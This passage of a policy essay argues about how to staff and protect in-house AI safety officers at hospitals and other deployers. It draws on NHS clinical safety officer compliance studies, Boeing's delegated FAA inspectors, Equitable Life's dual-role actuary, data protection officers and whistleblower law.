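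If a licence raised the cost of a $150,000 officer by 19%, the top of Hartley and Kleiner's range, a hospital with 500 doctors would pay an extra $57 per doctor and a clinic with six would pay an extra $4,750 per doctor. The clinic might give up its agent and answer messages more slowly, or its doctors might start pasting patients' messages into a chatbot that no officer had checked.

A shortage of safety officers, which economists count as a drawback, might make the officers slightly more independent, a benefit that a shortage of plumbers doesn't have. An officer whom other hospitals want to hire can more safely disagree with the chief executive. But the officer would have to be willing to leave, and the hospital could then hire someone more compliant.

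## Clinical safety officers in England's health service

England already has an officer much like the proposed one. Two national standards for health software require every hospital in the National Health Service (NHS) to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health professional. Before the hospital starts using a system, the officer works out how it could hurt patients. The standards cover almost any software used in patient care, including AI. This is probably the closest existing test of requiring deployers to have an in-house safety officer, and the results so far are poor. In 2025 the typical NHS organization had complete safety documents for only about a quarter of its systems.

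### Two standards, two officers

DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that use it. The first versions appeared in 2009 and the current ones in 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Each standard requires its own safety officer, so the vendor's officer checks the product and the hospital's officer checks how that hospital will use it. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires a suitable clinician on the team but not a clinical safety officer, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*.

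NHS England, which oversees the health service, outlines the officer's work in its guidance for general practices. If an NHS hospital bought the inbox agent, the officer might begin with a workshop in which doctors, nurses and IT staff go through each of the agent's functions and ask what could go wrong. They might answer that the agent could treat a message about chest pain as routine.

The officer would enter this in the hazard log, which lists every danger the team has thought of, the harm it could do, the measures that control it and the risk that remains. The measures here might be to have a nurse read every message that mentions pain and to retest the agent after each vendor update. The officer would then write the safety case and a clinical safety case report that summarizes it.

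The vendor writes a safety case too, and can reuse it for every customer. Each hospital must still write its own, because the risks depend partly on its staff and its other software. The vendor must tell the hospital about any safety measures it is leaving to the hospital. For example, if the agent is safe only when a nurse is on duty to receive urgent messages, the hospital needs to know that before it runs the agent overnight.

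The hospital must also reassess the risks when the system changes or is retired. This requirement would cover the update that made the agent mishandle chest pain, provided the vendor announced it.

The officer gives a clinical sign-off, and a hospital is not supposed to deploy a system before finishing its assessment. But the standards make "top management" accountable overall, so the hospital's leaders make the final decision to accept the remaining risk. NHS England's list of the officer's tasks doesn't include switching off a system that those leaders want to keep.

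A small general practice may have nobody suitable to serve as clinical safety officer. NHS England suggests that such a practice ask its local network of practices, or the body that commissions its services, for advice. The practice remains responsible for using the software safely, even if someone else does much of the assessment. A similar arrangement, in which clinics share a safety officer, would make an AI mandate affordable for a clinic with six doctors.

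The standards are less binding in law than NHS England suggests by calling them mandatory. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 required NHS bodies to "have regard to" such standards, which in English law generally means taking them seriously and having a good reason to depart from them. Parliament has since passed a stronger duty to comply, which came into force on 7 July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers from 5 February 2026. However, NHS England says that organizations need only have regard to the current versions of these two standards, and it expects future versions to be made under the new powers.

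### A licence for a different job

A clinical safety officer must be a senior clinician registered with a professional body, such as the General Medical Council for doctors or the Nursing and Midwifery Council for nurses. That registration licenses the officer to treat patients, not to do safety work.

Professional registration is fair evidence that a safety officer can do the clinical part of the job. A nurse knows what happens on a ward when a blood result arrives late, and which of two wrong messages would hurt someone. She also answers to a body that can end her career. But her registration doesn't show that she can do the rest of the job, such as recognising when a vendor has tested its product on unusually easy cases.

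Officers must also have training in clinical risk management. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) puts this training at only 9 to 12 hours, much of which officers do alone through online modules. By comparison, even the exam-free route to becoming an American radiation safety officer takes at least a year.

Some of these researchers work as safety officers. In their experience, good officers understand the technology, know how it fits into patient care, and have the confidence to challenge senior people during a purchase. Registration is decent evidence that an officer knows how the technology fits into patient care, but weak evidence of technical understanding or the confidence to challenge senior people.

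The rule also excludes people who might be good at the work, such as an engineer who has spent twenty years on the safety of aircraft software. Yet a surgeon with poor computer skills can become a clinical safety officer after two days of training. A hospital could put the engineer on the surgeon's team, but the surgeon would still have to sign off the work.

Even so, a legislature that wanted to act quickly might copy the English approach. It could require a hospital's AI officer to be a registered clinician and an insurer's to be an actuary, which would avoid the long wait for a new profession to train its first members. These officers would understand the harm and have a licence to lose, but the knowledge of AI would have to come from somewhere else.

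### A quarter, a third or a sixth

No national body monitors whether NHS organizations follow the standards, so until 2025 nobody knew how many did. In February and March of that year, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 organizations. Most were trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The rest were integrated care boards, which plan and pay for care in their areas.

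By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of those said how many systems they used, for a total of 14,747. A product used by fifty hospitals is counted fifty times, which makes sense because each hospital needs its own safety case.

Only 147 organizations, with 9,292 systems between them, gave enough detail for the researchers to work out how many systems were fully assured. "Fully assured" means that the organization has a safety case report from the manufacturer and another of its own. The results look inconsistent at first, because the percentages measure different things:

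| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 25.6% | Share of systems fully assured at the median organization | 147 organizations |
| 34.7% | Average of the organizations' own shares | 147 organizations |
| 17.3% | Share of all systems that were fully assured | 9,292 systems |
| 13.3% | Share of all systems with one report but not the other | 8,560 systems for one report, 9,014 for the other |
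| 70.1% | Share of all systems with neither report | 8,536 systems |

If a care board had two systems, both fully assured, and a trust had 100, of which ten were, the board would score 100% and the trust 10%, for an average of 55%. But only 12 of the 102 systems, or about 12%, would be fully assured. The real figures differ because organizations with more systems tended to have assured a smaller share of them. The last three rows add up to slightly more than 100% because some organizations answered only some of the questions.

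The 17.3% figure is probably the most informative for patients, because large trusts treat most of them and run most of the software. The median of 25.6% is better for judging how a typical organization behaves.

The researchers also say that more than 10,000 systems have no documented assurance. They counted 5,982 and assumed that the organizations that gave less detail had a similar share. That assumption is reasonable, but it may produce too low a figure, since trusts that can't find their safety documents may have fewer of them.

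The totals are less reliable than they look. One trust reported three systems and another reported 1,115. Trusts differ in size, but not by that much, and one organization had decided that the standards covered only its "five core EPR [electronic patient record] systems". A trust that counts only its big, well-run systems will report a better percentage. Oskrochi and colleagues therefore think the real gap is wider than their figures show.

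Sixteen organizations had fully assured none of their systems. Thirteen had fully assured all of theirs, but eight of those were care boards, which usually have only a handful. The fully compliant trust with the most systems had 50, so following the standards is possible, at least for a trust of moderate size.

The study did not separate AI from other software, but there is some reason to think AI is no better covered. In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) discuss AI tools that listen to a consultation and write up the notes, and describe well-meaning clinicians who start using such technology without understanding the safety requirements or their own legal duties.

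### One officer for about eighty systems

In August 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up study of the officers. It covers 211 organizations and 14,848 systems, slightly more than the first study, probably because seven organizations replied late. The main percentages barely changed.

Of the 211 organizations, 163 reported how many hours their safety officers worked, according to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* reports a mean of 1.1 full-time-equivalent officers per organization and a median of 1.0. Trusts averaged 1.3 and care boards 0.4.

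That is a small staff for the amount of work. The average trust in the first study had 107 systems, so 1.3 officers would have about 80 systems each. If a full-time officer works 1,700 hours a year, each system gets roughly 20 hours a year. An officer who spent an hour every working morning testing the inbox agent would use up its hours for the year in a month.

Even 1.1 is probably too high, because officers typically did the work alongside other jobs, and 22 organizations couldn't say how much time anyone spent on it. Eleven had given the role to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director. The researchers accept that this may make safety more visible at the top, and a vendor would find it hard to ignore a chief nurse. But senior leaders have the least time for the work, which includes reading hazard logs.

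The lack of dedicated officers is only one of four reasons the researchers give for the low compliance. Staff often misunderstood which systems the standards covered. Many organizations had no central list of their software, and some cited the missing list as their reason for refusing the information request. The assessments often came late or not at all. In the first study, one organization admitted that it didn't ask vendors for safety documents when it bought software. Another reviewed its older systems only when it upgraded them or after a serious incident.

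These problems make each other worse. A hospital without a list of its systems can't tell how many officers it needs, and an officer with no time won't compile the list.

The officers had reported similar problems in a 2024 survey by their national council. Patient Safety Learning's *Digital clinical safety in the UK, an open and informed position* (2025) summarizes their complaints as too little capacity, poor understanding of their role and a lack of support from senior leaders. The council's chair, Ben Jeeves, called the 2025 findings "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

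The NHS's patient safety specialists, who work on the safety of care in general, are also short of time. In a survey reported in Patient Safety Learning's *A formative evaluation* (2024), 38% of respondents had no formally allocated time for the role. The shortage therefore seems to come from how the NHS creates such posts rather than from anything peculiar to software.

### What a missing document means

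Nick Pavard, of the consultancy 8fold Governance, thinks people have read too much into the first study. In *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance* (Pavard, 2026), he argues that a missing document doesn't prove a system is unsafe. The manufacturer may have done a thorough assessment that the hospital never requested or didn't keep. Staff who have used an old system for fifteen years may know its faults well, and writing a safety case for it now could be a bureaucratic exercise.

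He also points out that no published evidence links more safety officers to better results for patients. The officers are clinicians, so assessments take time away from patients. They spend much of that time duplicating work, because officers at different hospitals record nearly the same risks for the same product.

8fold Governance sells clinical safety services, including officers. Two of the researchers, Oskrochi and Grimes, also sell such services, and their consultancy would probably gain from a rush to comply. Both sides therefore have a financial interest, though Pavard's doubts about hiring more officers don't obviously help his firm.

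He is right that the researchers counted documents, not injuries. But his example of the document the hospital never requested is less reassuring than he suggests. A manufacturer uses its safety case partly to pass on the measures it expects the hospital to take. If nobody at the hospital has read the safety case, some of those measures may not be in place, however good the manufacturer's own work was.

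Long use does not guarantee that software is safe either. Oskrochi and colleagues describe how QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator, gave some patients the wrong score in one widely used records system from 2009 to 2016. The fault affected at least 260,000 people. Doctors who used the calculator every day could not easily notice the errors, because a wrong score looks like a right one. An AI agent's mistakes can be equally hard to spot, so familiarity with an agent is a poor reason to leave it unassessed.

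A complete set of documents also doesn't guarantee that the safety work was done well. The researchers didn't judge the quality of the safety cases they counted, and they know of some that were barely altered templates or copies from another hospital. Mawson (2026), a clinical safety officer who runs a consultancy, makes a similar complaint in *How tick-box compliance risks patients’ lives* about both the companies that develop health software and the organizations that use it. This is another case of symbolic compliance, so even the 17.3% figure may overstate how well the NHS complies.

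Safety cases can be worthwhile when done properly. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* examined 13 safety cases from healthcare organizations and drew on 143 interviews. The safety cases covered patients' route through care, not just software. Teams and senior leaders liked having the dangers in one document, and the work sometimes uncovered previously unknown ones. But teams often struggled with the methods of analysis, which suggests that a day or two of training isn't enough.

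The English case is good evidence that a mandate doesn't do much by itself. The NHS has had the standards for more than fifteen years and has trained thousands of officers, all of whom were supposed to hold a professional registration. Yet most systems still lacked the documents the standards required. Trusts gave the officers too little time, boards took too little interest, and no inspector checked. These problems occurred together, so the studies can't show which matters most. Hiring a second officer, for example, might not help a hospital if its managers ignored both.

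The case shows that a licence can't make up for a lack of time. It doesn't show that a licence is useless, because the NHS has no unregistered officers to compare with the registered ones.

It is still unknown whether patients are safer where officers have enough time. Researchers could first check whether trusts with more officer time had assured more of their systems. Comparing the harm that software did at those trusts would be harder, because a trust that recorded little harm may have missed or not reported some of it.

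### The 2026 review

NHS England had begun to review the standards before the first study came out. The current versions date from 2018, when hospitals mostly installed a system once and updated it occasionally. Suppliers now change their software continuously, systems at different organizations share data, and hospitals use AI that the standards don't adequately address. Officers, hospitals and suppliers had also asked for clearer rules.

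Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. They also supported stricter rules for risky systems and lighter ones for the rest, which would answer some of Pavard's complaints. They found gaps in how the requirements cover AI and monitoring after launch, and they consistently thought the current ways of ensuring compliance were too weak. Many participants made their living from the standards, so their wish to keep them isn't surprising, but people in that position don't usually ask for tougher enforcement.

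A public consultation followed, which NHS England opened on 29 June 2026 and closed on 11 September. Several of its 41 questions would apply just as well to an AI officer:

- Should the standards still require a clinical safety officer, and does the role need a clearer definition?
- Should there be a defined supporting role alongside the officer?
- Could experienced people who aren't registered professionals become officers, perhaps with extra training or under a registered colleague's supervision?
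- What minimum qualifications should officers have?
- What support do officers need most? Protected time was one of the options.
- How should hospitals deal with old systems that never went through the process?
- Should the guidance extend to AI?

NHS England told respondents that any changes to the standards would probably come from the second part of the questionnaire, which asked whether to keep the officer and whether to vary the rules by risk. The questions about qualifications, protected time, AI and oversight were in the third part, which was optional and mainly concerned guidance and support. Guidance is unlikely to have more effect than a standard on hospitals that already ignore the standard.

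NHS England didn't ask directly whether a hospital should have a minimum number of officers for the systems it runs. On compliance, it asked what support organizations would find helpful and offered choices such as templates, workshops and mentoring. Inspections and penalties weren't among the choices, though respondents could propose them in their own words. The two studies' researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which already inspects hospitals, to enforce the standards.

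NHS England has promised a report on the responses and a proposed approach to revising the standards. It does not seem to have published either by early December 2026, so the 2018 versions still apply.

The government has moved faster on the related question of how to regulate AI in healthcare. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), in October it accepted all 44 recommendations of a separate commission, which had reported on 10 September, the day before the consultation closed. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026) reports that the plans include monitoring AI medical devices for as long as they are in use. An inbox agent would be monitored under these plans only if it counted as a medical device.

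## Can an employee overrule the employer?

England's clinical safety officers assess hospital software, but a hospital's leaders can accept the remaining risk and use the software anyway. A legislature could let an AI safety officer halt a system, as American rules let radiation safety officers halt unsafe work. The officer might still hesitate, because the employer would control the officer's salary, promotions and access to much of the information.

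Boeing and the British insurer Equitable Life both had in-house professionals who were supposed to put safety or solvency ahead of the company's plans. This check failed at both companies, but rarely because a manager openly overruled someone.

### Boeing's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its work to aircraft manufacturers. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the FAA. Boeing pays them, but in these tasks they are supposed to represent the regulator.

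In November 2016, while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees, and over 520 took part. According to the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, who got the results from a whistleblower, 39% of respondents thought they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. When Congress asked Boeing's chief executive about the survey, he emphasized that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. Evidently employees can know how to report pressure and still feel it.

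The Committee's most troubling example involves MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's input. In a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing wrote, reviewed, approved or received copies of these documents, and the Committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. MCAS later played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

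Fear may explain the four employees' silence, but the Committee didn't establish that. They may have thought the slow pilot was unusual, since the documents also gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, or that somebody else had passed the result on. A legal duty to send the regulator any test result that the company calls catastrophic would have applied in each of these cases.

Boeing rewarded speed. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved MCAS without knowing about the 10-second test or that the software relied on a single sensor. After the plane's first flight in January 2016, he received a bonus in shares, partly for helping to keep the program on schedule. The FAA's representatives, who did not include Teal, worked in a company that rewarded its managers this way.

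Going over the managers' heads didn't help much either. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned executives about overworked staff and production problems in the summer of 2018. He wrote to the board in February 2019 and got no reply, and the second crash came less than three weeks later. The FAA then took five months to arrange an interview with him. The Committee found no evidence that the problems he described caused either crash, but neither the board nor the FAA knew that at the time.

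In 2020 the FAA proposed a penalty of about $1.07 million over the independence of Boeing's inspectors. It alleged that employees in two units had reported to managers who weren't in approved positions, and that other managers had pressured unit members. According to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020), the alleged pressure included harassing people to inspect faster and threatening to replace them. Boeing declined to interview one manager in the program for a promotion after that manager reported undue pressure. Nobody was dismissed, so a rule against dismissal wouldn't have helped.

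#### The 2020 reform

Congress changed the system in December 2020. Under the US Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the FAA must approve each new member of a design company's unit, normally within 30 days, and can withdraw its approval at any time. The US Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft to interfere with a member's work, and the supervisor can personally face a civil penalty. Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving members duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

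The law has two weaknesses that a law for AI officers could avoid. First, the FAA must approve people who join the unit, but the provision doesn't require Boeing to get the FAA's consent before moving someone out. Second, members must report interference to an office inside their own company, which investigates before passing the report to the FAA.

Congress ordered an expert panel to review the system, and the panel interviewed more than 250 people. Its 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, credits Boeing's reorganization with reducing the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career could also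 take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's FAA work.

The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether the changes worked, and Boeing had none. FAA staff also told the panel that their managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's specialists and Boeing's unit members without consulting them. An inspector who resists pressure at work and is then overruled by the regulator may not resist again.

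Surveys suggest some improvement. In 2022 Boeing commissioned a survey of just over 1,000 engineers in the program, and 71% responded. The Spokesman-Review reports that 24% of respondents were concerned about retaliation for speaking out. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the survey, said that about 20% is typical at large multinationals. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that the number of concerns seemed to be falling. Still, people who represent a regulator should be less afraid than the average employee, since speaking out is their job.

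The pressure continued after the new law. The FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, an employee outside the unit pressured a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), alleged that managers had retaliated against two members who insisted that Boeing re-examine earlier work on the 777 and 787. One had already quit when the union filed a labor complaint to get a copy of Boeing's report to the FAA on the incident, which the union said it needed for the other's appeal.

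The best evidence in the inspectors' favour comes from Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing the final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weekly. The FAA (2026) says that production quality over eight months was comparable whoever issued the certificates, and in July it let Boeing resume issuing them for all such aircraft. The comparison is a good one because the factories and workers stayed the same from week to week. But everyone at Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing, and the quality of a finished aircraft may depend more on the factory than on the last person to inspect it. In November the government opened an audit of the FAA's oversight, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

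### One man with two jobs

Equitable Life had sold policies that guaranteed a minimum income in retirement. In 2000 it lost a court case over those guarantees, which left it with a £1.5 billion liability and forced it to stop taking new business. The government appointed a judge to lead an inquiry, which produced the *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (Penrose, 2004).

Roy Ranson became the company's appointed actuary in 1982 and was also its chief executive from 1991 to 1997. According to the minister's summary of the inquiry in the parliamentary record (Hansard, 2004), the appointed actuary had a clear responsibility to tell the board about the company's true financial position, and Ranson didn't keep the board fully informed. While he held both posts, he was supposed to warn the directors about risks he was taking as chief executive.

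The arrangement also left junior staff with no one else to take their concerns to. Penrose describes how Andrew Soundy, an actuary at the company, learned in about 1993 how it was dealing with the guarantees and approached Ranson. At most insurers, someone who failed to persuade the chief executive could have gone to the appointed actuary, but at Equitable Ranson held both posts.

Regulators could have prevented this. Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Findings of fact* summarizes an official finding that regulators wrongly approved Ranson's appointment as chief executive in June 1991 without making him give up the other post. For the next six years they failed to consider using their powers to end the arrangement. The Health Service Ombudsman, who also investigates complaints about government departments, concluded that the dual role had neutralized the "whistle-blower" the regulators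 relied on.

Chris Headdon, a later chief executive, disputed the inquiry's account. In Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO slams Penrose*, he blamed the crisis on the court, which he said had found a guarantee nobody had thought existed. The ruling may explain the size of the bill, but not why the board knew so little about the risks.

Ranson was a qualified actuary, so his profession could discipline him. *Is the end in sight for Equitable Lifers?* (Farrow, 2007) reports that the Institute of Actuaries expelled him in 2007, ten years after he stopped running the company. Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO escapes action* reports that the financial regulator had decided not to investigate because he was 73, retired and unlikely to work in the industry again. The threat of losing a licence may deter someone in mid-career, but it matters less to someone about to retire.

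A government review of the whole profession followed, HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005). It found that some professional standards had been weak or ambiguous, that people thought commercial interests influenced them, and that nobody actively monitored whether actuaries followed them. It recommended independent oversight, which began in April 2006, according to the Professional Oversight Board's *The Actuarial Profession’s progress in implementing the recommendations* (2006). The financial regulator had already begun to require life insurers' auditors to take advice from a second actuary. These reforms depended less on an individual actuary's courage, because someone else would now review the same numbers.

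### Data protection officers

Data protection officers have some of the protections that Boeing's inspectors lacked. Articles 37 to 39 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, require an officer at public bodies and at organizations whose core work involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data, such as health records. The officer can be an employee or a contractor.

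Under the GDPR, an employer must involve its data protection officer in good time in every question about personal data, and provide the resources the job needs and access to the data and the systems that process it. The employer may not tell the officer how to carry out the job's legal tasks, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and deals with the regulator. But the officer's tasks are to advise and monitor, and the GDPR doesn't give the officer the power to stop anything.

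In 2023, national regulators surveyed organizations and their data protection officers about how the role was working, and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the regulators, published the results in January 2024. Most officers said they had the necessary knowledge and received no instructions on how to do their tasks. But the regulators found organizations that lacked a legally required officer, officers with too little time or money, officers whose other jobs created conflicts of interest, and officers who didn't report to top management. People answering a regulator's questionnaire have reason to make things sound better than they are, so these problems are probably more common than reported.

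The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in 2018 after deciding to outsource the role. German law allows an employer to dismiss such an officer only for a serious reason, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that member countries may give this extra protection, so long as it doesn't keep someone in the post who is no longer qualified or isn't doing the job. In a 2023 case involving X-FAB Dresden, the court ruled that officers have a conflict of interest if they also hold a job that involves deciding why and how the organization processes personal data.

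The EU has a stricter rule for its own institutions. They may dismiss their data protection officers only with the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside regulator. This seems the clearest precedent for protecting an AI officer, though a few dozen public bodies are much easier to supervise than thousands of hospitals.

Some governments have tried to narrow the requirement. A British bill would have replaced data protection officers with a senior manager responsible for privacy, but it lapsed before the 2024 election, and the data law Parliament passed in 2025 kept the officers. German politicians have considered dropping a national rule, stricter than the GDPR, that requires an officer wherever at least 20 people regularly process personal data by computer. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would loosen several parts of the GDPR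 but, as drafted, would not change the rules on officers.

### Doing the dull work

Formal protection doesn't make colleagues listen. In *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), the organizational sociologist Ruthanne Huising studied two groups of safety staff at an American research university, one handling radiation and the other biological hazards. Both had formal authority over the laboratories but needed the cooperation of scientists who disliked being told what to do.

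The radiation staff kept doing routine chores themselves, such as checking laboratories for contamination, while the biosafety staff had handed most of their chores to others to concentrate on expert advice. Huising found that scientists deferred more readily to the radiation staff. The chores took them into the laboratories regularly, where they learned how the work was really done, solved small problems and got to know people. Their requests were more likely to be practical, and the scientists were more likely to trust them.

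This evidence comes from one university, and radiation differs from biology in other ways that might affect compliance, such as its older and stricter regulation. But the explanation is plausible, and a hospital could apply it cheaply. An AI officer who spends an hour each morning beside the nurses who read the agent's drafts will hear about problems that are never logged. A doctor may also accept a sudden shutdown more easily from someone who fixed an annoying fault last week.

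Few of England's clinical safety officers could spare the hour, though. An officer who depends on being liked may also put off an unpopular decision, so this kind of influence works best alongside a formal power to stop.

### What whistleblower law covers

For decades, Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act has protected American nuclear workers who report a safety violation to their employer or the regulator, or who refuse to take part in one. A worker punished for doing so has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate them and pay lost wages. The worker has to show that the report or refusal contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

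That is a strong legal position, but it helps the employee only after they have been harmed and have won a case. EU medical device law has a simpler rule. A manufacturer must have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, and that person must suffer "no disadvantage" within the organization for doing the job properly. "Disadvantage" is broader than dismissal, so it ought to cover a missed promotion like the one at Boeing, though the employee would still have to prove why the disadvantage occurred.

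California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most powerful models. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

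This law is meant for concerns like those of the two OpenAI employees who warned about unmonitored tests. It wouldn't cover a hospital's AI officer, because the hospital doesn't develop such models. The officer would have to rely on general whistleblower laws or those protecting healthcare workers, which vary by state.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The bill would protect workers who report AI security weaknesses or violations of federal law, and let them take retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor. But it wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a system, and an officer who faced retaliation could seek a remedy only after their career had been damaged.

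### Protections for an AI officer

The table matches protections to the failures they would address. The ratings are based on the cases above and the earlier studies of nurses, risk officers and actuaries.

| Protection | Failure it addresses | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| No pay tied to launches | Boeing rewarded a project leader for keeping to schedule | Fairly well: actuaries who were company officers set reserves in ways that suited the company, and changing auditors' incentives in Gujarat made them more honest |
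| Own budget and protected time | NHS officers have about 80 systems each | Fairly well: infection control worked best with enough staff |
| No second job running what the officer checks | Ranson was both actuary and chief executive | Moderately: one clear disaster, and similar rules in Canada and the EU |
| Access to systems, logs and test results | The FAA never learned of the 10-second test | Moderately: several failures fit, but no study has tested it |
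| Reporting line to the board | Ranson controlled what Equitable's directors heard | Moderately: one study of banks supports it, but Boeing's board ignored Pierson |
| Outside consent for dismissal or demotion | Boeing managers could retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings | Weakly: good legal precedents, but no evidence about results |
| Route to a regulator | OpenAI's employees got nowhere with executives | Weakly: Equitable's regulators were passive and the FAA was slow |
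| Written record when overruled | FAA managers overruled specialists without consulting them | Weakly: useful to auditors, but little use if nobody reads it |

Pay is the easiest to fix. A hospital could pay its officer a fixed salary with no bonus, and let a committee of the board decide on raises. The executive who bought the AI agent should have no say in them.

A rule requiring outside consent would have to cover demotions, pay cuts and changes of duties as well as dismissal, because an employer can make a job unbearable without ending it. It would also need a deadline. The FAA has 30 days to approve a new unit member, and a health regulator could have the same time to decide whether a hospital may remove its officer. In the meantime, the hospital could suspend the officer on full pay and put a deputy in charge. The regulator should at least have to speak to the officer before deciding,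 because officers would be little safer than before if it approved every request without question.

A reporting line to the board, like the one in the White House accord, is useful only if directors respond. Pierson had written to every Boeing director. An AI officer could have a fixed place on the agenda and meet the committee without managers present, and the committee could be required to answer each written concern within a set time.

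The officer may not know what to ask for, so access to information needs to come with a duty on other people to provide it. The hospital could require staff and the vendor to tell the officer about certain events, such as a failed test on urgent messages, whether or not anyone thinks they are important. A manager who restarted the agent over the officer's objection would also have to sign a short written explanation, and a copy would go to the board and the outside auditor.

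None of these protections requires the officer to hold a licence. Ranson's licence didn't make him an independent check on himself, and FAA approval didn't stop managers from pressuring Boeing's inspectors.

### When the officer is wrong

A well-protected officer could also do harm by shutting systems down too often. Suppose a hospital's agent handles 600 messages a day and staff can answer only 400 without it. After a three-day shutdown, 600 messages would be unanswered. If one in 200 describes an emergency, three people would be waiting for urgent help. An officer who switches off the agent because of a minor fault could therefore harm patients more than the fault would have.

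The officer can avoid some of this by stopping only part of what the agent does. If the agent mishandles messages about chest pain, the officer might send every message that mentions pain to a nurse and let the agent keep booking appointments. This should be the usual response when the fault is narrow and the officer understands it. When nobody knows how far a fault extends, the officer may have to switch off everything.

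Managers also need to be able to argue with the safety officer. Boeing's expert panel heard that some people had started to see heated technical discussions as interference, and that some employees hesitated to discuss compliance with each other. American law on interference sensibly concentrates on threats, harassment and conflicting duties. A manager may be right that a test was badly designed, and telling the officer so isn't a threat.

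The remaining disputes would go to appeal. The stop should stay in force during the appeal, or managers could restart the agent just by filing one. The officer would give written reasons within a day, and a small panel would decide within two or three days. The panel might consist of a director with no responsibility for the agent, a clinician who uses it and a safety officer from another hospital. It shouldn't include the executive who bought the agent. A group of small clinics could bring in the whole panel from outside.

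The panel would need to consider both what happens to patients while the agent is off and what might happen if it is turned back on. The panel could allow a partial restart, for example with a nurse reading every reply until the vendor fixes the fault. If it ordered a full restart, its members would sign the decision, and the officer would keep the right to go to the regulator.

An appeal also protects the officer, who can act on incomplete evidence knowing that others will review the decision by the end of the week. The hospital shouldn't penalize an officer just for losing an appeal, because someone who stops a system only when certain will often stop it too late. If the panel overturned nine of an officer's ten stops, the board would have good reason to investigate. The officer might have poor judgment, or the panel might favor the agent too much, and the board would need someone from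 outside to review the ten files and determine which.

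## What the officer would need to know

If an appeal panel overturned nine of an officer's ten stops, someone would have to work out whether the officer or the panel had poor judgment. That is hard without some agreement on what good work looks like, and Choi doubted that the people who build AI agree much on this. But checking how a hospital uses an agent is a different job from building one. Much of it resembles what engineers, auditors and nurses have done with other equipment for decades, and a course could teach that now. The parts that depend on how AI models behave are much less settled.

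### The officer's seven tasks

Before the hospital switches on its inbox agent, the officer has to describe what the agent will do and what could go wrong. The established method is hazard analysis, which England's clinical safety officers already do in their workshops. In one version, called failure mode and effects analysis, the team also rates how bad and how likely each failure would be, and whether anyone would notice it. Hospitals use it for jobs like giving out medicines, and it works just as well for the path a message takes from the patient to the agent to the nurse. It works badly for the model itself, because nobody can list all the ways a language model might misread a message, whereas a pump has a limited number of parts that break in familiar ways.

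Leveson, who helped lead the task force that opposed licensing software engineers, developed a method that suits an agent better, called systems-theoretic process analysis. It starts from harmful actions instead of broken parts, so the team doesn't need to know why the model would make a mistake. The team takes an action, such as cancelling an appointment, and asks what happens if the agent does it when it shouldn't, fails to do it when it should, or does it too late.

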